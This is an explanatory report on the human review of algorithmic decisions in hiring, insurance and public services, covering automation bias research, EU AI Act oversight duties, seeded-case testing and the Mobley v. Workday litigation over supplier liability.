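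The experiments were artificial in other ways. Wilson and colleagues used CVs written by AI. Aylin Caliskan, the senior author, told the University of Washington that "getting access to real-world hiring data is almost impossible". Most participants in that study had at most moderate experience of hiring, though experience made no clear difference to the results. The European experiment used professionals, but asked them to guess how many sums a stranger could do in five minutes, which skill in recruitment doesn't help with.

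People may also be more careful when the case is real. A hotline worker who ignores a report could leave a child in danger, while someone in an online experiment risks at most a few euros. But neither the CV experiment nor the European one put participants under the pressures of a paid job, such as a daily quota or a manager who tracks overrides. If managers punish staff for departing from the software's forecasts, as the patients suing UnitedHealth allege and the company denies, staff have a reason to leave even obvious errors uncorrected.

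In interviews, the European professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. This suggests quotas and targets could easily outweigh a reviewer's doubts about a recommendation. But the studies here don't measure that effect, and the 90% figure from the CV experiment doesn't estimate how often recruiters follow their software. The experiments are better evidence that advice can change people's decisions than of how often it will in a particular office.

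### Green's case against oversight mandates

Green uses this kind of evidence to argue that laws requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise the official's freedom to disagree with the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He found that none of the seven properly defines "meaningful", and that they rely on reviewers having abilities that people mostly lack.

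Reviewers find it hard to catch errors partly because governments usually adopt an algorithm expecting it to predict better than their staff can, then ask the same staff to recognise when it is wrong. Explanations of the algorithm's output don't reliably solve this, and in some experiments they made people trust incorrect advice more.

Green's main concern is that lawmakers who assume oversight works may allow an algorithm they would otherwise consider too inaccurate or unfair. His example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS risk scores in sentencing so long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory. There is no reason to use a score that can't change any sentence, and if the score can change one, the court should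 have decided whether it was good enough to do so.

Oversight can also shift blame to the reviewer. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial-recognition match, the technology companies blamed the officers who had used the system. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have checked the match, but they didn't choose to buy such an unreliable system.

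Green proposes that an agency should have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable, with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm. Green doesn't want governments to give up human judgement or ban all algorithms.

Green may be too pessimistic about reviewers. The hotline staff caught many serious errors, and the court trial found no significant harm from letting judges overrule the tool. Green mentions the hotline study himself and accepts that better training and design might help, though he doubts they could solve the problem completely. The evidence since then suggests that reviewers sometimes catch errors but can't be relied on to do so.

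Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides accuracy. The legal article *Better together* counts accountability and empathy as parts of fairness, along with equal treatment. A patient may reasonably want a doctor to consider her circumstances and answer for the decision, even if the doctor is no more accurate than the software. This is a good reason to involve a person, though a weak one if the doctor never opens the file. It doesn't justify using a model that would be unacceptable without human oversight.

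Some critics of current policy would keep oversight but require proof that it works. Walter (2023) argues that organisations should rely on human monitors only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in the case at hand. Wilson and colleagues argue in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that policies calling for a human in the loop fall short, but they don't recommend removing people from hiring decisions. These positions are close to the first stage of Green's proposal.

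His second stage is harder to apply outside government, because an employer or insurer has no electorate to approve its software. A regulator could still ask a company for evidence about its reviewers. A high override rate could mean that reviewers are catching mistakes or that they are making them, so the company would have to measure how many of the system's errors they correct and how many of its correct recommendations they override.

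## What would make human review effective?

An employer can comply with most rules on human review by giving a recruiter the authority to reject the software's recommendations. Whether she corrects its mistakes also depends on her working conditions, such as how much time she has for each file and how her manager reacts when she disagrees with the software. The law covers these conditions only in general terms.

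### What the law counts as review

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a decision that gets only a token human review still counts as automated. European regulators say the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If the reviewer routinely applies the software's output and never influences the result, the decision is still automated.

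The Dutch data protection authority, which fined Uber over its automatic deactivations, published guidance in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Netherlands*, the guidance requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. A recruiter who reads only a score and a summary written by the same software would probably not meet this requirement.

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which apply from December 2027, divide the work between two organisations. The provider, which develops or supplies the system, must design it so that people can oversee it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, those people must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

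- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system in a particular case
- stop the system safely

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, which uses the system, to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Otherwise, the deployer can largely organise oversight as it likes.

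None of these provisions sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. The duty on automation bias is particularly hard to enforce, because a regulator can check whether a provider warned reviewers about the bias, but reviewers who know about it can still have it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) also argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The deployer controls much of the context, such as a recruiter's daily workload.

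The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, studied more than 30 employers' use of automated recruitment tools. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports the regulator's March 2026 finding that employers often relied solely on the tools, without effective human oversight. The sample is small and may not be typical.

### One applicant or a thousand

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They argue that effective oversight usually needs at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do damage. Systemic oversight looks for faults across many cases and can lead to retraining the model or reorganising the work. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties.

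Their hiring example is a system that scores recorded video interviews. One component transcribes the applicant's answers, and a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants rates the applicant's fit from 0 to 100. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for people whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower their scores. Three kinds of overseer watch for this:

| Overseer | What they watch | What they can do |
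|---|---|---|
| Hiring manager | Sound quality and transcription errors for one applicant | Ignore the score and assess the applicant herself |
| Technician | Accuracy and fairness measures across groups of applicants | Warn the others or stop the scoring |
| Compliance officer | Problems that the others report | Decide whether they are fairness problems, stop the scoring and propose a fix |

However careful the hiring manager is, she can't do the technician's job. Suppose the fault takes an average of five points off the scores of non-native speakers. An applicant who should have scored 63 gets 58, which is a perfectly ordinary score. Even if the manager kept a tally, she would have too few cases. Say she handles 100 applicants, 20 of them non-native speakers, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error, which is roughly how far luck alone would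 move the gap between the two averages, is:

15 × √(1/20 + 1/80) ≈ 3.8 points

A five-point gap could therefore easily be due to chance. With 1,000 applicants, 200 of them non-native speakers, the standard error falls to about 1.2 points, and a five-point gap is very unlikely to be chance. The technician would still have to compare transcripts with recordings to find the cause. But someone who looks only at averages won't notice that one applicant's microphone failed, which the manager would hear at once.

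Gaube and colleagues found a risk in the example that two overseers could each leave a problem to the other. An employer can reduce this risk by deciding in advance who must act on which signal, for example how large a gap means the technician must stop the scoring. The framework is a planning tool. The researchers also applied it on paper to air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but didn't test whether organisations that use it make fewer mistakes.

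### Judging before seeing the score

One way to keep the software from influencing a reviewer is to have her read the application and record her decision before she sees the score. If the two conflict, she looks again, and the employer keeps both answers.

Some radiologists already make their own judgment before seeing an AI's suggestions, according to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions use personal data. It also describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI's suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of their experience. This shows that advice can mislead experts, but it doesn't show that judging first protects them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on oversight in software security, recommends judging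 first but treats its benefit as a hypothesis with only indirect support.

Explaining the recommendation would be quicker, but it can lead reviewers to make worse decisions. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. Incorrect recommendations with simple, easily understood explanations made their choices less accurate.

The main drawback of judging first is the time it takes. If reading an application takes five minutes and checking a recommendation takes one, the employer loses most of the time it hoped to save. It could have recruiters judge first on a random tenth of applications, which would raise the average from one minute to about 1.4. The employer would then learn how often its recruiters' judgement differs from the software's, but the other nine-tenths of applicants would get no extra protection.

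For the most serious decisions, two people can judge independently. If each catches 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84%. They will probably catch fewer if both have already seen the same score, because they may be misled in the same way.

### Low override rates and seeded cases

An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The 5% override rate could mean that the officers checked each recommendation and found nearly all of them sound, or that they approved them without much thought.

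Suppose two insurers each review 1,000 recommendations:

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations that reviewers correct | 18 | 18 |
| Correct recommendations that reviewers override | 2 | 2 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Share of errors corrected | 90% | 18% |
| Wrong decisions that remain | 4 | 84 |

In ordinary work, neither insurer can fill in this table, because it doesn't know which recommendations are wrong. It can estimate the figures using seeded cases, which are files with a known answer. Suppose each insurer adds 50 files with wrong recommendations to the queue without telling reviewers which they are. If reviewers treat these files like any others, insurer A's will catch about 45 and insurer B's about nine, a difference much too large to be luck. The insurers also need some seeded files with correct recommendations,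 because a reviewer who overrode every recommendation would catch all 50 errors.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also proposes comparing the override rate with the system's measured error rate. This can expose a reviewer who never overrides a system that is wrong 5% of the time. But matching rates are weak evidence of effective review, because a reviewer could override 50 correct recommendations in 1,000 and accept all 50 wrong ones.

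Airport security uses seeded cases to keep screeners alert as well as to test them. Threat Image Projection adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows the screener whether she caught them. The EDPS recommends similar exercises for reviewers of automated decisions, though it gives no figures on how much they improve detection. These exercises needn't take much time. A reviewer who reads 50 files a day from a system that is wrong 1% of the time sees an error every two days on average. Two seeded errors a day would add 4% to her workload, and she would encounter errors five times as often.

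The results of seeded-error tests apply only to the kinds of error the organisation seeds. A recruiter may catch every seeded application from an unlicensed nurse and still miss that the model undervalues career changers. Someone also has to remove the seeded files before they affect a real person. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, recommends such tests only where they won't affect individuals or harm reviewers' performance.

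### Time, reasons and targets

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives a simple condition for whether proper review is possible at all. Let V be the number of outputs that need review, L the time it takes to review one properly, and C the reviewers' available time. Then:

V × L ≤ C

Suppose an insurer's system proposes 600 denials a day and a proper review takes ten minutes, for a total of 100 hours. Ten reviewers who can each concentrate for six hours provide only 60 hours, so either 240 files go unread or each file gets six minutes. The insurer may not see the problem in its own figures, because they include only the errors that reviewers catch, and hurried reviewers catch fewer.

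A time floor, which is a minimum time before the software accepts a reviewer's decision, would have prevented the 1.2-second denials that Cigna's doctors reportedly signed. But with a floor, this insurer's backlog would grow by 240 files a day unless it hired seven more reviewers or proposed fewer denials. A floor also can't ensure that the reviewer reads the file, and it wastes her time on simple cases. A limit on the number of files per shift, which the EDPS checklist suggests, would let her spend less time on easy files and more on hard ones.

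The checklist also recommends recording and analysing every override. If ten reviewers give the same reason, the organisation has probably found a fault in the system. But if reviewers have to write a reason only when they disagree, agreeing is easier. Asking for a one-line reason in every case, or in a random sample of agreements, would reduce the incentive to agree.

Management can also discourage staff from reviewing decisions properly or overriding them. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job-seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to do so. The European Data Protection Supervisor reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. In Australia's Robodebt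 scheme, many of the staff responsible for checking debt notices processed them without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume.

The checklist therefore recommends letting reviewers halt the whole system when they suspect a general fault, without risk of reprisal. A ban on reprisals is hard to enforce, because a manager can criticise a reviewer's speed without mentioning her overrides. Not assessing reviewers on speed, or giving at least as much weight to their results on seeded cases, would help more, though the organisation would then have to tolerate some reviewers who are slow for no good reason. A target for overrides would be no better than a target for speed, since reviewers could meet it by rejecting correct recommendations.

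### Files that nobody flagged

Reviewers can't correct a case they never see. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, points out that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on the reviewers' competence. Participants in the grading exercise by Faas and colleagues preferred to concentrate on borderline answers rather than check everything. This is a sensible use of limited time but misses errors in cases that don't look borderline.

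*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the difference for SNAP, the US food-benefit programme. In one plan, staff review only the cases that an AI flags. In the other, some of the unflagged cases also get an ordinary review. The main simulation assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors it is able to detect and that staff correct 80% of the errors it flags. The table shows how many jurisdictions would reach the target for payment errors when one of these assumptions changes:

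| Changed assumption | Flagged cases only | Flagged and ordinary review |
|---|---|---|
| AI flags 60% of detectable errors | 17 | 25 |
| AI flags 100% of detectable errors | 21 | 27 |
| Staff correct 60% of flagged errors | 17 | 24 |
| Staff correct 100% of flagged errors | 21 | 27 |

Adding ordinary review makes the programme less dependent on the AI's ability to find errors. It helps slightly less when staff fail to correct flagged errors, because flagged cases don't get a second, ordinary review. These results come from a simulation, so they depend on its assumptions and don't measure what real staff would achieve.

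Suppose the recruiter who reads the top 25 of 100 applications also reads five chosen at random from the other 75. The woman whom the software ranked 60th now has a one in 15 chance of a person reading her application. Five of those 75 applicants are good, so the recruiter would find one of them in about every third vacancy. That gives any one applicant little protection, but after 30 similar vacancies, the employer would have read 150 low-ranked applications and found about ten good ones, enough to estimate roughly how many good applicants it was losing.

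The EDPS warns that sampling usually happens after a decision has taken effect, and that errors affecting people outside the sample may go unnoticed. It recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. An insurer should go further and review every proposed denial of nursing care before it takes effect, because a patient who goes home too early may not recover from the mistake. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* favours individual approval for actions that are severe or hard to reverse. For large numbers of reversible actions, it predicts that checking a sample would catch more errors than asking people to approve each one, but nobody has yet tested this directly.

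### Testing the review before using the system

With all these designs, the organisation still decides for itself whether its review is good enough. Green proposes institutional oversight for government agencies, which would have to justify a system and show an outside body that the review works before using the system. The EDPS describes a related approach by the legal scholar Johann Laux, who calls it "institutionalised distrust" because it assumes that reviewers may be biased or mistaken. Organisations would have to explain why they need the system and publish the results of testing their human oversight. Supervisors would serve limited terms, and affected people could challenge the arrangements in court.

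An insurer could test its reviewers on old claims for which independent clinicians have established the right answer. One group would decide the claims with the model's recommendations and another without them, and the insurer would compare both groups with the model alone. If reviewers using the model made as many serious errors as the model did by itself, the insurer couldn't rely on them to make an unsafe model acceptable. The reviewers would need to work under their normal time limits, because they would probably do better with half an hour for each file than they do on the job.

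The outside body also needs the power to refuse. In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm.

Small organisations can reasonably object that the test costs too much. If 20 reviewers each decide 100 claims at ten minutes a claim, the test takes about 333 hours, plus the clinicians' time. A large insurer can afford that more easily than a company that hires ten people a year, which can't. A supplier could run one test for many small employers, although the result might not apply to an employer whose recruiters have less time. The EDPS accepts lighter oversight for systems that pose less risk.

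Delaying a new system to test it can do more harm than using it untested, because the old process continues to make mistakes during the test. Suppose an insurer decides 10,000 claims a month, and a new system with human review would cut wrongful refusals from 5% to 3% of claims. A three-month test would lead to 600 wrongful refusals that the insurer could have avoided. But if the system would raise the rate from 3% to 5%, using it without a test would cause 200 extra wrongful refusals every month until someone noticed.

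If the organisation would take a year to notice a failure, the untested system would cause 2,400 extra wrongful refusals. Assuming the test gives the right answer, testing prevents more harm than it causes unless the system is more than 80% likely to be an improvement. Few organisations could justify that much confidence without a test, because reviewers often fail to improve on a model. The case for testing is weaker if the organisation would notice a failure within weeks and could repay everyone affected.

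An insurer can also reduce the harm from delay by introducing the system in stages. It could start with automatic approvals, where a mistake does the patient little harm, or use the system for a random share of claims and compare the results with the rest. Approval to use the system should lapse after a major update, because a retrained model may make errors that the reviewers haven't learned to recognise.

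## Who is answerable, the supplier or the organisation that uses the system?

An employer that rents recruiting software chooses whom to hire, and it can train its recruiters and set its own threshold for screening out applicants. Usually only the supplier can retrain the model. When the software wrongly screens out an applicant, each company can blame a decision that the other made.

### One model, two employers

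An employer that chose a written rule, such as rejecting anyone without a nursing licence, can answer for it. With a learned system, the supplier usually chooses the training records and the label the system learns to predict. The employer sets the cut-off score, and its job adverts influence who applies.

Suppose a bank and a warehouse rent the same model, and 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to each. The bank advances anyone who scores at least 80, and the warehouse anyone who scores at least 50.

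| | Men who advance | Women who advance | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 20% | 12% | 0.60 |
| Warehouse | 70% | 66% | 0.94 |
| Both together | 45% | 39% | 0.87 |

The model gives women fewer very high scores, which matters much more at the bank because its threshold is so high. A supplier that checked its customers' combined results would find a ratio of 0.87, which passes the four-fifths guideline. The bank could calculate its own ratio of 0.60, but it would need the supplier's training records to find out whether a bad label was the cause. A woman who scored 76 and appealed to the bank could learn its threshold, but perhaps not why she scored below it.

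In insurance, the supplier and the user can belong to the same group, as naviHealth and UnitedHealthcare do, but Humana faces a lawsuit over a tool from a rival's subsidiary. Several public bodies share responsibility for ETIAS. The court case that has gone furthest on how to divide responsibility is about hiring.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in a California federal court in February 2023. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, he argued that the company's screening software discriminated by race, age and disability. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs with Workday's customers and been rejected each time, but he sued only Workday, the supplier.

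A hundred rejections are hard to interpret without knowing how well the applicant fitted the jobs. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, gives the plaintiffs' figures for 2024, when Workday's recruiting software handled more than 356 million applications and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If Mobley had that chance each time, independently, the probability of 100 straight rejections would be below 0.05%. With a 2% chance each time, it would be about 13%.

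Mobley also had to show that discrimination law applied to Workday. The federal laws he relied on cover employers, their agents and employment agencies, and Workday said it was only a software company. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it didn't contain enough facts to place Workday in any of these groups. Mobley then filed a more detailed one.

The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, supported him. *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers* summarises the agency's argument that a supplier becomes an employer's agent when the employer gives it significant authority, for instance by relying on the results of a selection procedure that the supplier runs.

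In July 2024 Lin ruled that Workday wasn't an employment agency, because Mobley hadn't shown that it found candidates for employers. But she accepted that it could be an agent. According to Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), she distinguished Workday's software from a spreadsheet. An employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants doesn't delegate the job of rejecting them, but Mobley alleged that employers had delegated that job to Workday.

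Lin also worried about a gap in the law. She imagined a supplier that secretly designed its software to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using it wouldn't know, so they wouldn't be liable for intentional discrimination, and if the law didn't cover suppliers, nobody would be. Her example involves a deliberate act, but she dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination. His surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group.

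One of Mobley's rejections arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Lin thought this could be a sign of automation. Seyfarth, a law firm that advises employers, points out that an employer's own minimum requirement could produce an equally fast rejection. The rejection would then be automatic, but it would come from a rule the employer chose, not from a learned model.

In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a preliminary collective action, which people must choose to join. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, notes that the legal standard at this stage is low. Workday objected that employers used its features differently and that applicants had different qualifications. Lin found that the applicants had enough in common for now, because Mobley had plausibly described a "unified policy" of using Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen people. More than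 15,000 people have since joined.

### Who has the evidence

A discovery order of 29 May 2026 shows how divided control can keep evidence from the people who need it. Magistrate judge Laurel Beeler refused the plaintiffs' requests for Workday's bias tests and its customers' applicant data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains why.

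She held that attorney-client privilege protected the bias-testing data, because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had told the public that it tested for bias, but merely mentioning the tests didn't oblige the company to reveal them. According to a PYMNTS summary, Workday did have to produce the historical data underlying its tests, so the plaintiffs could run some analyses of their own.

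Under Workday's contracts, the applicant data belonged to its customers, and Beeler found that Workday had no legal right to obtain it on demand. Yet when the plaintiffs subpoenaed customers, some told them to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to work together on a solution. She also ordered Workday to hand over reports on the make-up of its own workforce, because it uses the same tools in its own hiring.

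Workday has voluntarily published one analysis, *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight*, in which an outside firm compared outcomes across demographic groups when Workday itself used Spotlight, one of the disputed features. This is more than many suppliers publish, but it covers only one employer's applicants, and nobody outside the company can check whether the privileged tests gave similar results.

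The privilege ruling gives lawyers good reason to advise suppliers to run bias tests through their legal departments, and Maatman and colleagues give roughly that advice. Some protection is reasonable, since a company that had to give every bad result to its opponents might stop looking for bias. But an employer deciding whether to rent the software, or a rejected applicant, may then never see the best evidence of whether it is biased.

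### The June 2026 ruling

On 22 June 2026, Judge Lin allowed claims against Workday under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act to continue. Workday had argued that the Act couldn't apply to people who lived outside California and sought jobs outside it. Lin reasoned that it could, because Workday allegedly designed and operated the tools from its Californian headquarters (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). She also relied on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that makes an agent liable for its own part in discrimination. Mobley and the other plaintiffs therefore don't have to prove first that each employer broke the law.

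Lin also let one plaintiff argue that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as medical leave. Workday told Reuters that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). That doesn't answer the allegation, because a career gap can be a proxy for illness as well as for sex.

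Lin struck out a race claim by an Asian American applicant and a theory that Workday was a direct employer, because she hadn't given the plaintiffs permission to add either.

The age claim depends on the unsettled question of whether federal age discrimination law lets job applicants sue over disparate impact. Workday argued in January 2026 that it doesn't, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. Lin disagreed, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. If an appeals court later sides with Workday, the federal age claim could fail however good the statistics are.

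### Can millions of applicants sue together?

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action, in which members are normally included unless they opt out. They allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, and that the AI therefore repeats existing biases. Workday disputes this.

Workday opposed the request on 10 November and also asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says the proposed classes would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers over six years. Its main factual arguments are:

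- Two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job advert, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters.
- Each customer decides whether to switch a feature on and how to configure it.
- There is no evidence that the software scored most of the 15,000 people who joined the age claim.
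- Applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't.
- The plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data had no ages in it, and gave no opinion on what caused the outcomes.

The point about different features is sound. Spotlight and Fetch came from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024. Proof that one model disadvantages older people would be weak evidence about a model trained on other data. Lin could address this by treating each feature separately. Differences between customers are harder to address, because a feature with the same name could have almost no effect at the warehouse and a large effect at the bank.

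Combined figures can also suggest discrimination where there isn't any. Suppose a shop advances half of its applicants and a law firm advances a tenth, and both treat men and women identically. If 800 men and 200 women apply to the shop, and 200 men and 800 women to the law firm, then 42% of the men advance overall but only 18% of the women. A standard statistical method corrects for this by comparing people within each job and then combining the results, so the problem isn't a reason to refuse group treatment in every such case. But the method requires detailed data about jobs, settings and applicants, much of which Workday's customers hold.

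The comparison between the 112 employers and the other 500 is weaker than it looks. Employers reject most applicants with or without AI, so applicants will report rejection and silence from both groups of employers. Detecting an effect would require comparing how often similar older and younger people advanced at each group of employers.

The hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, people who joined the age claim could still sue separately, but few could afford the experts. As of December 2026, no court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone, and Lin has so far ruled on whether the allegations are good enough to proceed.

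### Eightfold's scores

A lawsuit against Eightfold, another recruiting supplier, avoids the need to prove discrimination. In Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026), two job applicants allege that the company used hidden AI to collect information about people and score them from 0 to 5 for employers. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026) reports further allegations that Eightfold scraped data on more than a billion workers and that its software discarded low-ranked candidates before anyone saw their applications. Eightfold has denied scraping social media.

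The Fair Credit Reporting Act, the US law that lets people see and correct their credit reports, also covers reports that companies sell to employers, such as background checks. If Eightfold's scores count as such reports, Eightfold must follow procedures to keep them accurate and let people dispute errors. Employers would have duties too, including showing applicants the report before rejecting them because of it.

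This would give applicants much of what they lack in *Mobley*. An applicant would learn that a report existed and could challenge a wrong job title without collecting statistics on thousands of other applicants. She would have no remedy under this law, though, if the data was accurate but the model undervalued people like her. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) lists the case in the same federal court in April, and there seems to have been no ruling since on whether the law covers these scores.

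### The EU AI Act's division of labour

The EU AI Act assigns duties in advance to both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system. Besides their duties on human oversight, the main ones are:

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Check the training and test data for bias and gaps | Make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative |
| Information | Write technical documentation and instructions | Follow the instructions and tell people that it uses the system |
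| Faults | Monitor the system after selling it and correct problems | Monitor its own use and report risks to the provider |

A deployer can also become a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, changes it substantially, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. An employer that tells a general chatbot to rank CVs could therefore take on the provider's duties, including documenting a model it didn't train. The chatbot's supplier normally has to help unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Many small employers could not comply, which may be a good reason for them not to rank applicants this way.

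Some deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a high-risk system. They are public bodies (such as border authorities), private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it will affect, how it could harm those people, who will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They then send the results to the regulator. Most private employers don't have to do this assessment, though they will usually need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, which also considers risks to people's rights but concentrates on the use of their data.

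The high-risk list treats the three fields in this way:

- **Hiring** is on the list, including software that filters applications or evaluates candidates.
- **Insurance** claims decisions by private companies probably fall outside the list. Public authorities' decisions on who can receive benefits or healthcare services are on the list.
- **Border screening** is on the list when a system assesses the risk a traveller poses or helps officials examine a visa or asylum application. Checking that a passport is genuine is not.

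A listed system can be exempt from the duties if it does only a minor task, such as converting CVs into a standard format. This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so software that ranks applicants will almost always be high-risk.

The postponement to December 2027 covers everything on this list, including the impact assessment. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market generally remain exempt until their design changes significantly. This leaves an important uncertainty for learned systems, because retraining can change a system's decision rule without changing its design.

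The EU AI Act does not entitle a wrongly rejected applicant to compensation. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability that would have made it easier to prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, cover software and can make its manufacturer pay for injuries and damaged property, but not for discrimination alone. An applicant would therefore normally have to rely on national equality law or the GDPR.

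### State laws in the United States

The United States has no federal law on AI in hiring, and the Trump administration has moved away from disparate impact, the legal theory that *Mobley* depends on. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. The EEOC is therefore unlikely to bring a similar case, though private plaintiffs can still sue.

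Several states have added their own rules. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, describes those of Connecticut, Illinois and Colorado:

| State | Who is answerable | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut (SB 5) | The employer, which can't use its reliance on automated technology as a defence to a discrimination claim | In force since 1 October 2026; wider duties to notify people start in October 2027 |
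| Illinois (HB 3773) | The employer, if its use of AI has a discriminatory effect | In force since January 2026 |
| California (civil rights regulations) | The employer, and a supplier that screens applicants on its behalf | In force since October 2025 |
| Colorado (SB 26-189) | Developer and deployer, on Mills's account | Signed in May 2026, replacing the state's 2024 AI Act |

Connecticut's rule stops an employer from blaming the software, but it doesn't ban biased software or establish that a rejection was unlawful. The state's human rights commission may consider an employer's bias testing, though testing doesn't guarantee protection. California's regulations also require employers to keep data from automated systems for four years, which would help with disputes like the one over Workday's applicant data.

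Colorado's position is less clear. Its 2024 law required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the state postponed and then replaced it. Mills says the new law keeps the reasonable-care standard. That claim is uncertain because Mills's second article, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026), gives the same bill number to a Connecticut law about layoffs. The same article lists a Californian bill, SB 947, which would ban employers from using AI alone to dismiss or discipline workers and was awaiting the governor's decision in September.

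Federal politicians have tried to override such laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he criticised Colorado's by name in the order. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so that would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. Even a federal ban on state AI laws might not affect the Californian claims in *Mobley*, because they rest on a general discrimination law that applies equally to recruiters who don't use AI.

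### Supplier, user or both?

The best argument for making suppliers liable is that they can find and fix a fault in the model once for everyone. Suppose 500 employers rent a model with a fault that costs each of them €2,000 a year in harm they must pay for, and finding the fault would cost €50,000. No single employer would spend that much to avoid paying €2,000 a year, but a supplier that had to pay for the full €1 million a year would.

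But a supplier can't easily prevent a customer from setting an absurd threshold or using a model for the wrong job. If it had to pay for all such mistakes, it might raise its prices or refuse small customers, and employers would have less reason to be careful. The employer also knows what the job requires and makes the final decision. The applicant would also find it simpler to sue the employer, because she knows who rejected her and may never have heard of the supplier.

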